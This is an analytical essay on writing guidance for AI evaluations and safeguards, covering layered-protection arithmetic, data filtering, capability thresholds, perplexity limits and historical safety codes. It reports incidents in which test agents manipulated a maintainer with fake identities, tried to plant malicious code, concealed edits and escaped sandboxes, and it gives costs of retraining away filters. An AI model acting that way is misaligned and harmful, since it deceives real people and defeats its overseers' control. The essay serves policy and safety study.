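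Setting out the argument this way lets a critic challenge a particular claim instead of the developer's general confidence. But many of the inputs, including the number of attempts and how long people persist, come from expert judgement. The uplift model also assumes that the number of independent attempts is the same each year. Clymer and colleagues say that some of their assumptions are false, though a developer can make each one cautious. They call the result a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

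In a simulation of a shared bypass, the safeguards suddenly stop working and the risk takes three months to cross the acceptable limit, so a response within one month is fast enough. However, the simulation assumes that news of the bypass does not attract more attackers, and the one-month figure is arbitrary. The approach also doesn't suit harms that need only a few requests or a few days. A monthly correction would come too late for an attack as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra's five-hour break-in on the Zero Energy test.

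### What the guidance asks developers to do

The existing guidance standardises the work of assessing safeguards without setting a pass mark. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, asks a developer to:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop and what the developer assumes.
2. Describe the planned safeguards, including those that limit access and those that keep the others effective.
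3. Gather evidence that they work, with outsiders producing or reviewing some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and explain why.

A committee could adopt these steps now. An outsider can check whether a developer stated a requirement before testing or brought in a third party. But the fifth step leaves the developer to decide what is enough.

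*Frontier Mitigations*, which the Forum published that June, is mainly a catalogue of safeguards and their known weaknesses. It covers testing layers individually, to find the faulty part, and together, to find faults that arise only in combination. "Some developers" and outside researchers had begun to explore converting such tests into an estimate of the remaining risk. The Forum's list of publications, which runs to July 2026, includes no newer general report on safeguards. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) still leaves each firm to decide which safeguards are sufficient.

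The taxonomy of biological safeguards lists limitations for every technique and uses an asterisk to mark "consensus" techniques, which are those mentioned in every member company's safety framework. In July 2025, refusal training and automated monitoring of inputs and outputs had the asterisk, while monitoring users for abuse over time appeared in only some of the frameworks. The asterisk is useful information about industry practice, but a reader could easily mistake it for a rating of effectiveness.

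GovAI's recommendations are closer to a measurement standard. Companies would report results on shared benchmarks, along with false alarms and how easily testers got past the safeguards. They would report separately on each major way they offer a model, because a service for vetted scientists may have weaker filters than the public one. GovAI also sketches composite "safeguard levels" for judging protection against different attackers. Such a level would need a rule for combining layers, which would again have to account for dependence between them.

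### The price of undoing a filter

Developers sometimes release a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, for anyone to download. Users of these open-weight models can remove output filters and avoid account monitoring. One remaining safeguard is to filter the training data so that the model never learns certain material. Researchers have measured fairly clearly how much effort it takes to overcome this safeguard, but not how often it fails.

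In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters on protein sequences. They removed viral proteins from the data for some models and compared these with unfiltered models of the same size. One test measured how well the models predicted the effects of mutations. As model size increased, the filtered models improved only 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99 per cent as much on other proteins.

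The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing data. Even for the largest model, restoring the lost performance took no more than 20 hours on a single advanced chip and cost $47 to $79. AISI, which took part in the research, described the safeguard as effective and selective but "not necessarily durable".

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), an earlier study of text models by O'Brien and colleagues, reported more favourable results. Filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile training, whereas other safeguards had typically failed after a few dozen. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that those 10,000 steps would cost less than 100 dollars. Both descriptions are accurate, so a guide that measured durability only in training steps could make a cheap attack look expensive.

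The price excludes the work of finding suitable data, although most of the relevant protein data are public. Cheaper attacks may also exist. The researchers trained each model only once and used a single design. Their tests measure how well the models predict protein properties, and nobody has a benchmark that converts this skill into a risk of harm. The cost also rose with model size, so a much larger model might be considerably harder to restore.

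The filter's removal is a problem for LOPA because it lasts. Someone who has paid the 79 dollars can copy the altered model, and the filter's chance of failure is then 1 for everyone who uses the copy. Maiwald and colleagues suggest also controlling access to the models or the data, but one advance could weaken several such measures. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes how combining agents with specialised tools may create abilities that testing each separately does not reveal. AISI has tested whether coding agents can rebuild published biological tools from limited information, which would let users get around restrictions on the originals.

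### Using layers without figures

Layered safeguards are still worth using without these numbers, because a developer can know that another layer helps without knowing the total risk. In the earlier example, a filter that misses half of the attempts that get past refusal training still halves the number that succeed. The Frontier Model Forum goes further, arguing that layers hedge against errors in measuring the risk. If a developer has underestimated what a model can do, an extra safeguard may limit the damage.

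This is a good argument for adding layers, but it doesn't establish how many are enough. AI guidance is much like the American chemical industry's code before LOPA, which left "sufficient layers of protection" undefined. Extra layers also have drawbacks, including blocked research and less privacy, so adding another cannot always be the answer. Officials may have to decide quickly whether the existing layers are sufficient. In *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, SecureBio argues that governments should build systems for such decisions before a model's release forces them to decide under pressure.

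A made-up figure would be worse than none. If a guide printed 0.01 as a typical failure rate for an AI filter, developers would probably copy it as uncritically as the fuel-depot analysts copied theirs, then multiply it by another 0.01 for a second safeguard. A committee can recommend layers of safeguards and require tests of the whole system without printing default failure rates.

### The data that would support a figure

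*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) distinguishes problems on which experts lack a scientific consensus from those where organisations have yet to apply what experts agree on. Reliability figures for safeguards involve both kinds of problem. Nobody can list all future bypasses, but developers could already collect much of the data needed to estimate how well safeguards perform against current ones.

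They could begin by estimating the number of attempts. Suppose a company secretly adds 200 test attempts to its ordinary traffic, and its monitors catch 160, or 80 per cent. If the monitors also catch 40 real attempts in the same period, the company can estimate that there were about 50 real attempts in total. The estimate will be too low if real attackers are harder to spot than the testers, but it does allow for attempts that the monitors missed.

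For each known attempt, the company would need to record which layers it passed, in what order, and which versions of the model and filter were running. These records would show how often the filter misses requests that refusal training lets through. The company would also need to record when each new bypass appeared, how many people used it and how long the repair took. The Frontier Model Forum already suggests tracking how well detection systems and interventions work and how the sophistication of attacks changes over time. It also warns that extensive logs intrude on users' privacy, so a guide would have to limit what companies keep and who can see it.

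Any one company may see too few bypasses to estimate these rates well, which is one reason to share incident data. Pooled records could supply the separate rates that go into the calculation, as equipment records do for a chemical plant. They would not directly show how often catastrophes happen, since there should be none to count.

A developer could then make a limited claim, such as "In 3,000 trials of these methods against this version in March, testers found no bypass." By the rule of three, that supports a failure rate below 0.1 per cent for those methods and that version. The figure would lapse when the developer changed the safeguards or someone published a new method.

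## Choosing threat models and risk thresholds

Anyone writing rules for tests and safeguards has to decide which harms to prevent. AI developers largely agree on the main ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published in April 2025, names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, advanced cyber threats and some kinds of autonomous behaviour. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes the same three as the usual grouping.

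*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) compared 12 developers' policies. Eleven named biological or chemical weapons. Six named automated AI research, in which a model does the work of expert researchers and speeds up the development of its successors. Some policies also covered models that copy themselves to other servers, manipulate people on a large scale or deceive their developers. Cohere's policy was the outlier and covered malware, child sexual exploitation, insecure code and illegal discrimination.

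Agreement among 12 companies on a list of threat models is weak evidence that the list is complete, because the companies can read each other's policies and their findings are therefore not independent.

### From a threat model to an action

A developer turns a threat model into a rule in four steps:

1. Describe who could cause the harm, by what route, and where an AI model would help.
2. Identify the capability that would make this route much easier. That capability is the threshold.
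3. Choose tests that would show whether a model has it.
4. State what the developer will do if it does.

OpenAI's policy sets two thresholds for each hazard, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches "High" needs security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before release. A model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards against the harm itself during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

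Developers differ in how they define even the most familiar threshold, the one for biological or CBRN risks. The table gives four versions as of late 2025.

| Developer | Whom the model helps | To do what | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them | Not stated |
| OpenAI | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
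| Google DeepMind | Groups with low to medium resources | Cause additional severe harm in reference scenarios | A world without generative AI |
| G42 | Someone with only introductory biology experience | Develop a biological weapon | Not stated |

The increase in risk attributed to a new model depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a novice has a 1 per cent chance of success with the tools of 2021, 4 per cent with a model already on sale and 5 per cent with a new one. The new model makes success five times as likely as in 2021, but only a quarter more likely than the existing model does. A developer who always compared a new model with the last one might never find a large increase, even if ten releases, each making success a quarter more likely than the one before, together made it more than nine times as likely.

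The size of the increase is even vaguer. Anthropic's threshold was "significantly" helping, and OpenAI's was "meaningful" assistance. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted mostly from other high-risk industries. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and overall scores ran from 8 to 34 per cent. The scores reflect what the companies promise in writing, not what they do, and the scoring involved judgement. Anyone can check the wording, though. A company that promises to act on "severe" risk has told outsiders little about when it will act, whereas chemical companies set themselves numerical limits for LOPA.

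Microsoft defends its qualitative thresholds by saying they give it flexibility while the understanding of frontier risks is still developing. A numerical threshold would be hard to use. In the uplift study described earlier, detecting a rise in novices' success from 40 to 55 per cent took about 170 people in each group. Detecting a rise to 45 per cent would take about 1,500 in each group. Few developers could establish whether a model had crossed a threshold of five percentage points before they replaced the model.

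A guide can still require a developer to name the person, the task and the baseline, since none of these requires measurement. It can also require a commitment to thorough elicitation. Nine of the 12 policies in METR's comparison had capability thresholds, but Magic's and xAI's did not commit to thorough elicitation. Those two policies also relied most heavily on quantitative benchmarks, which can give false reassurance when elicitation is weak.

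The Frontier Model Forum published three documents on thresholds between February and June 2025, according to its *Publications* list. The first company policy had appeared in September 2023. Industry guidance also followed company practice in the case of LOPA, but chemical companies had been using a method for years before that guidance appeared, whereas AI developers had mostly been stating intentions.

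### Harm during development and testing

Most developers planned to act on their thresholds before releasing a model. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) warned, in its section on *Responsible capability scaling*, that harm could come sooner. Merely developing a dangerous system could cause harm if the system leaked, if someone stole it or if something went wrong during internal use. But release remained the main checkpoint, although companies use their best models internally for weeks or months beforehand. Anthropic had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues.

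In July 2026, testing caused harm. The UK's AI Security Institute was comparing two simulated computer networks by having seven models try to break into them, and it ran the exercise 122 times. As was common practice, the institute gave the models open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, to measure the most the models could do.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that agents acted against real people and organisations in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them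 look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

The activity began on 25 July. Nobody was watching the evaluation in real time. On 28 July the institute's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

The agents were trying to complete their task. Errors in some prompts made the task seem impossible without exceeding its scope, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed. Nobody had told them to stay off the wider internet or to avoid manipulating people. The institute had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

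Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs included such actions. This is good evidence that the behaviour is possible, but 21 per cent is not a sound estimate of how often the model would do it. The runs were not independent, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The institute is also unsure when the agents understood that their targets were real.

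On 21 July OpenAI disclosed another case, in which two of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had gained access to three real organisations from a test environment that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet. Two of the three organisations learned of the access only when Anthropic called them, according to the security company Check Point's *Three AI security disclosures, fourteen days*.

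These incidents show a conflict within evaluation guidance. Good elicitation requires evaluators to give a model tools, time and freedom, and to remove its safeguards, but the more faithfully they do this, the more dangerous the test becomes. A release threshold would not have helped, because the institute was running the kind of test developers use to find out whether a model has crossed one.

The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October it had restricted internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of its evaluations and their environments, and was resuming most of its testing. On 28 September it had reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, the same kind of attack on shared software, more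 often than earlier OpenAI models.

On 12 October AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) described "risks now emerging earlier, during AI development itself", and acknowledged that progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk. The institute plans to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards, but does not want to impose requirements.

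That month, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published more detailed guidance. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's explicit or implicit limits. Including implicit limits matters because the UK institute had not written down the limits that its agents broke. The guidance also defines a near miss, so organisations can count these events before anyone is hurt.

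Much of this guidance does not depend on a capability threshold. An organisation can limit network access to an approved list, prepare a way to shut agents down and assume that agents will find misconfigurations, regardless of benchmark scores. This makes such practices easier to codify than rules that apply only once a model has a given capability. They still depend on judgement about severity, and the agencies list a severity scoring system as future work.

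### When a developer changes the rule

The version of Anthropic's policy in METR's comparison included conditions for halting development. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could become less safe. In November the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement's organisers cited the February decision, and more than 1,000 people signed within a week.

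The benefit of one AI developer pausing alone depends partly on what other developers do, because a competitor's model may expose the same people to the same danger. Anthropic's argument would make little sense for a chemical plant, where a company that shuts down a dangerous reactor protects the people who live next to it even if its competitors keep theirs running.

But a promise to pause matters most when competitors are not pausing, and under this argument the company would not have to keep it then. Other companies can also adopt this reasoning. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies already measured risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could let the whole industry weaken its standards together. They also found earlier revisions that weakened commitments without a clear justification.

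The February change altered the response and not the threat model, so evidence about biology or hacking could not settle whether it was right. A guide should distinguish between these two kinds of change. A developer who raises a threshold because a danger turned out to be smaller is making a scientific claim that others can check. If the developer instead keeps the threshold but drops the response, they should have to state that they are making a claim about competition.

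### A single yardstick for every developer

If one developer pausing alone achieves too little, developers could adopt common limits. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on 30 November 2026 for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026) says in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improved.

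Eight days earlier, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), had proposed measuring perplexity, which is how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

If *p* is the probability that a model gave to the token, or fragment of text, that actually came next, then:

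loss = the average of −ln *p* over all the tokens

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of about 2.08 and a perplexity of 8. Lower values are better for both. Developers measure them after pretraining, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems, writing code or being helpful.

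A limit on pre-training perplexity is attractive because developers can calculate perplexity without arguing about what counts as "severe", and unlike many benchmarks, it has not become obsolete. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider such a limit harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case. They think it would be good, but less good than other ways to slow development.

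On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as a basis for a limit. The Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技 summarised these drawbacks in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

Kaplan mainly objects that loss doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of general ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, yet scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, similarly reads OpenAI's graph as showing little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and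 GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable.

Ivanov estimated this gap in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, general ability rose about 52 per cent as fast as among the best open-weight models overall, with a 95 per cent interval of 35 to 75 per cent. If that held for the leading companies, a fixed limit would cut the pace of progress by about half at most. Ivanov doubts that it would necessarily hold, especially once developers had a reason to put all their effort into other methods.

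Kaplan also warns that developers could raise their perplexity without making a model weaker. Larsen and colleagues suggest how. It is surely possible, they write, to build an extremely capable model that does not use the letter Z. Suppose the model with a perplexity of 8 gives a probability of one in a million to every token containing a Z, and that these make up 1 per cent of the test text:

loss = 0.99 × ln 8 + 0.01 × ln 1,000,000 ≈ 2.20

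Its perplexity rises to 9, though it is about as useful as before. An auditor would spot this trick, but a subtler change to the training data might pass as an ordinary design choice.

The last drawback on Kaplan's list is that developers would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning instead, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes a related point in Anthropic's reply, that developers could use the time under a limit to find better ways to train models.

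Comparing different companies' models is also difficult, as Mowshowitz points out, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a word into two tokens and gives each a probability of one in four, while another treats the word as a single token and gives it one in sixteen. The two predict the word equally well, but their perplexities are 4 and 16. Measuring loss per character would correct for tokenization, but not for differences in the training data or the choice of test text.

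Pachocki had acknowledged several of these problems, including that perplexity is detached from evaluations that developers can act on. That problem is the hardest for someone drafting a threshold. A biological threshold comes with an account of how people could be hurt, though developers struggle to measure whether a model has reached it. Developers can measure perplexity, but nobody knows which dangers appear at a perplexity of 8 and not at 9.

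Kaplan proposes tracking three other things alongside loss: a model's general ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The last two are closer to recognisable threat models, but measuring them would bring back the problems that made perplexity an attractive alternative. For now, a committee could ask developers to report loss on a fixed text across their own successive models, where comparisons are easiest, and set no limit on it.

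### Searching for hazards instead of listing them

All these thresholds except perplexity start from a danger someone has already named. In Stelling and colleagues' assessment, most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. Lists of known dangers have failed before, as OSHA's list of reactive chemicals did. A HAZOP team avoids this problem by applying guide words to a plant's design intent, so the guidance specifies how to search rather than what to find.

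A general-purpose model has no design intent comparable to that of a cooling line, which should deliver a certain flow of water. The same model may write a poem, check a contract or plan an experiment, and its developer did not design the internal steps that produce each answer. It isn't clear what "more" or "reverse" would mean for the model as a whole.

The systems that people build around a model do have purposes. The UK institute gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, which is specific enough for guide words. A team examining that test might have produced these rows:

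| Guide word | Applied to | Deviation | What happened in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other than | Destination of internet traffic | The agent contacts people or projects outside the test | An agent tried to get malicious code into a public project |
| As well as | Contact between agents | Agents in separate runs share information | One agent left messages and accounts that later agents used |
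| Part of | Instructions | The prompt gives the goal but not the limits | Nobody told the agents to avoid manipulating people |
| No | Permitted solution | The agent concludes that it cannot succeed within the rules | Errors in some prompts led agents to that conclusion |

This is too easy in hindsight, as it was with Crawley's offshore water tank. A team in early July might have written down "agent contacts outsiders" and decided that no model would do it.

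An AI team cannot check that judgement with physics, as a chemist can, because nobody can calculate what an agent will do when it believes its task is impossible. The team can simulate that situation and watch the agent, as the institute did with GPT-6 Astra. But the results may change with the next model, so the team would have to repeat the search for each one, whereas a HAZOP of a cooling line remains useful until someone alters the plant.

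A related method, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), has been tried at least once. In 2025 Simon Mylius applied it to a published safety argument for controlling an AI agent. An analyst using STPA examines each control action in a system, such as a monitor blocking an output, and considers what happens if it is missing, wrong, badly timed or too short. Mylius found that STPA could reveal causes of failure that a less structured analysis might miss. The trial was a paper exercise, so it can't show how many real failures the method would catch.

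A committee could already prescribe a search of this kind for test facilities, safeguards and model release procedures. It could specify who takes part, when they must repeat the search and who follows up on each action. For the model itself, guidance would still have to rely on known threat models and open-ended testing.

Testing whether guide words add anything would take little work. Several organisations have had incidents during testing, and some have surely had unpublished near misses. These organisations could give the original test plans to two teams that don't know the outcome, one using guide words and the other relying on experience, and count how many of the actual failures each team predicts.

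## Deciding whether to write guidance now or wait

A committee could run that trial of guide words before publishing anything on searching for AI hazards, or it could publish a provisional procedure and run the trial while people use it. Engineers faced the same choice with steam boilers and software, and those histories show some of what followed.

### The case for writing now

AI developers test and release models with or without guidance, so if a committee waits, each company will decide its own practice. The Frontier Model Forum chose to write guidance in 2024 even though it considered the science immature. But there are now many such documents, and some of the standards experts whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed felt overwhelmed by the number of overlapping texts from consortia, institutes and standards bodies. A committee might now do more good by reconciling existing guides than by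 writing another.

Writing a practice down also lets critics compare and correct it. *The Emerging Consensus on the Software Engineering Body of Knowledge* (2000), a paper on an attempt to set out what software engineers should know, points out that nobody can validate a licensing examination until people agree on what the discipline contains. Publishing the Nelson curves likewise let critics correct them, because the curves were specific enough to be shown wrong.

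Even a crude minimum standard can prevent an obvious omission. Nobody was watching in real time when agents in the UK institute's evaluation began to act against outsiders, and a one-line rule on monitoring would have dealt with that. But a minimum procedure won't catch faults that the available inspection methods can't detect. In March 1905 a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. According to Thomson's *Learning from Ignorance* (2013), an inspector had examined the boiler the previous December, and the inquiry blamed a hidden defect. Inspectors at the time relied mainly on their eyes, and better ways to find cracks came into use decades later.

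In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) argues that waiting for proof before making AI policy may also mean waiting until an accident happens, and that the proof may never come, because AI companies do much of the research on their own products and have become more secretive about it since 2020. Tobacco companies spent decades paying for research that cast doubt on the harms of smoking. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". Hiscott would start with rules about process, such as documenting risks and monitoring models after release, because these would produce the evidence needed for stricter rules.

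That is a good reason to make companies collect and publish data. It does less to justify any particular test or threshold. It also counts against consensus guidance that the companies write, since a reader who distrusts their research has the same reason to distrust their guidance.

### The case for waiting

People may mistake consensus for proof. In 1999 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for computing professionals, opposed the licensing of software engineers, calling it "premature". According to Communications of the ACM, the ACM's Council thought that the public would read a licence as an authoritative statement that the holder could build reliable software, and that the field knew too little to give that assurance. A guide makes a weaker claim than a licence, but readers may not notice the difference.

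A measure can also give false assurance if its designers do not understand the danger. Nancy Leveson, a software safety specialist, drew this lesson from steam engines in a 1992 paper, reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). Early engineers fitted boilers with safety valves and with lead plugs meant to melt if the boiler overheated. Explosions became more frequent anyway. The engineers did not fully understand what happened inside a boiler, and operators had a financial reason to override the devices. The number of boilers was growing too, so the devices did not necessarily make boilers more dangerous. But the episode shows that engineers could agree on a remedy, publicise it widely and still be wrong about how much it would help.

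Companies may invest in an early choice before anyone has tested it. Leveson's example is N-version programming, in which separate teams each write their own version of a program and a computer takes the majority answer. Like the safeguards in LOPA, the versions have to fail independently. If each of three versions is wrong on one input in 1,000, and all three share a tenth of those errors, the vote fails more than 30 times as often as it would if the errors were independent.

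By 1992 most computerised airliner systems used the technique, and government agencies had certified systems on that basis. Experiments had meanwhile cast doubt on the assumption of independence, and therefore on the claimed reliability, but by then manufacturers had designed aircraft around the technique. Leveson also noted that people with a financial interest in a technique sometimes dominate the drafting of standards.

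Early rules can be too strict as well. Critics blamed Britain's slow adoption of electric power on its detailed high-voltage regulations, which included an insulation standard stricter than necessary. Many British engineers replied in the 1890s that the rules reduced fires and injuries, and that American companies had developed faster but had more accidents. The rules may have both slowed adoption and made electricity safer.

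In *Software Engineering's "Body of Knowledge"*, Kaner expected licensing to seriously harm the profession. The opponents of licensing were only partly independent of one another, because Kaner served on an ACM panel about safety-critical software and Leveson co-chaired an ACM task force on the same subject. Leveson and ACM still wanted to improve practice. Leveson proposed standards that set general criteria for an acceptable method, without naming one, and make competent people responsible for choosing it. ACM promised to support research and identify standards of practice.

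### Comparing the cost of error with the cost of delay

A small calculation illustrates the disagreement between the two sides. Suppose research will establish in three years whether a practice works. If it works, using it in the meantime would prevent 10 units of harm a year. If it doesn't, it will cause 4 units of harm a year, through wasted effort and misplaced confidence, until people stop using it. The committee gives the practice a 60 per cent chance of working.

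expected benefit of writing now = 0.6 × 10 × 3 = 18

expected harm of writing now = 0.4 × 4 × years in use = 1.6 × years in use

The two are equal if people would keep a failed practice for about 11 years. If they would abandon it after two years, the expected harm is 3.2 and the committee should write the guidance now. If they would keep it for 15 years, the time the IEC took to replace its first HAZOP standard, the expected harm is 24 and the committee should wait.

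Nobody could supply real figures for AI. But the example shows how two people can agree about the evidence for a practice and disagree about publishing it, because only one of them expects mistakes to be corrected quickly. It also shows why the decision to publish or wait can differ between practices in the same field. A needless rule to keep logs uses some storage and reduces privacy somewhat, whereas a wrong threshold could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

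The calculation assumes that publishing guidance has no effect on the research. Hiscott expects process rules to speed research up. Guidance could also slow it down if funders decided that the question was settled.

### Steam boilers

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) was founded in 1880. More than 2,000 boilers exploded in ASME's first decade, according to its *The True Harnessing of Steam*. About 100,000 were in service by 1890, so roughly one boiler in 500 exploded each year. ASME introduced a code for testing boilers in 1884 but produced one for building them only in 1914. By then Massachusetts had adopted its own rules, after the Grover explosion and a 1906 explosion at a shoe factory in Lynn.

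ASME's first boiler code was 114 small pages long. It defined the maximum allowable working pressure, the minimum distance between rows of rivets and the minimum capacity of relief valves. Engineers did not yet have a theory of how metal cracks, but manufacturers could follow these rules without one. Engineers commonly allow for what they do not know with a factor of safety. If they calculate that a boiler would burst at 750 pounds per square inch, a factor of five limits its working pressure to 150. The margin has to cover poor steel, corrosion and mistakes in the calculation.

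The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also requires a safety margin, to allow for weak elicitation, later improvements in a model and ways around its safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers often omit this margin when they apply their thresholds. Setting one would also be harder than for a boiler, because an engineer knows that 150 pounds is a fifth of 750, but nobody knows whether ten points on a benchmark is a wide or narrow margin.

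Some manufacturers opposed the code's limits on pressure, several railway managers wanted different inspection rules, and other critics found the text too complicated. Most American states and Canadian provinces later wrote the code into law.

Deaths did fall in the long run. An insurer's records showed 170 explosions and 259 deaths in the United States in 1880, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, although ASME gives 159 explosions. Explosions killed 383 people in 1905, about 15 per cent of them at the Grover factory. Thomson reproduces a graph in which American explosions fall to almost none by about 1970, despite much higher steam pressures. Plumbing & Mechanical's *Boiler pressure vessel accidents up 24 percent in 2000* reports 14 deaths in 2000. The National Board, an organisation of boiler inspectors, still counted 2,087 incidents in North America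 in 1996, but its count is not limited to catastrophic failures.

In its history of the code, ASME calls the safety record of equipment built to the code "outstanding" but gives no figures. Much else changed over the same period:

- Steel had replaced wrought iron in boiler drums before 1900, and boiler makers had adopted an insurer's standards before ASME wrote its own, according to Brennan, in *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*.
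- Welding replaced rivets, whose holes concentrated stress and could let in corrosion.
- Inspectors gained gamma-ray images in the 1930s and dyes that reveal surface cracks in the 1940s.
- Operators ran boilers more carefully, and scientists learned how metal fractures.

The code itself spread some of these advances, since later editions covered welding and inspection, so its separate contribution is even harder to estimate. The causes of accidents offer some evidence. *The Causes of Boiler Explosions*, an article from the period when states were first considering boiler laws, traced most explosions to poor design and careless operation. By 2000 the leading cause of boiler accidents was operator error or poor maintenance. An effective construction code would produce this shift, but so would better steel. A historian could learn more by comparing states that adopted the code early with states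 that adopted it late.

Britain, which had enforced high standards since the late nineteenth century, offers a rough comparison. In 1905, boiler explosions killed 14 people there and 383 in the United States. The United States had about twice as many people, so population alone cannot explain the 27-fold difference. Differences in the number, age and type of boilers might explain some of it.

Researchers have studied steamboats more rigorously. Between 1816 and 1848, 233 American steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people. Early laws required compensation for victims' families but set no criteria for inspection, and they did not reduce explosions. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* used data on explosions, deaths and traffic to estimate the laws' effects. It found that the 1852 law, unlike the 1838 law, sharply reduced explosions at first. But the risk from boilers per passenger-mile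 had been falling steadily since the beginning. The study suggests that the government's support for basic research may have mattered more than its regulation.

The Franklin Institute in Philadelphia spent six years investigating why boilers exploded, using experimental apparatus that the government paid for. The investigation exposed popular errors about the causes and recommended both design guidelines and legislation. The researchers were able to study boilers and write rules for them in the same project.

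A committee writing about AI has neither an established theory nor a large record of failures to draw on. Supporters of early codification can fairly point out that ASME wrote its rules before engineers understood fracture, but ASME did so more than a century after the first high-pressure engines and could learn from thousands of explosions.

The delay also did harm. If annual deaths stayed between the figures for 1880 and 1905, roughly 8,000 to 11,500 Americans died in boiler explosions in the years between ASME's testing code and its construction code. Nobody knows how many of them an earlier code would have saved.

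### Software engineering

ACM and the IEEE Computer Society began working together in 1993 to make software engineering a recognised profession. One of their projects was a guide to the Software Engineering Body of Knowledge, or SWEBOK. In the late 1990s the Texas board that licenses engineers asked the two societies to help it write an exam for software engineers.

After opposing licensing in May 1999, ACM's Council set up two task forces, one to assess SWEBOK and the other to study safety-critical software. In June 2000 it withdrew from the joint committee, which it believed had become too closely tied to licensing.

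Immaturity was only part of the objection to licensing software engineers. They would have had to qualify as Professional Engineers, whose examinations covered fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. An ACM task force also expected licensing to have little or no effect on safety, in a passage that Ray (2015) quotes, and noted that SWEBOK deliberately left out the special knowledge that most safety-critical work requires. A licence based on the guide would therefore have been least useful for judging who was competent to write software that could kill people.

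The IEEE Computer Society continued without ACM, and its 2004 guide became an ISO/IEC technical report. The society later asked the public to review a third version with updated topics, and its *Call for Reviewers of Knowledge Area Descriptions* still listed certification and licensing among the guide's purposes.

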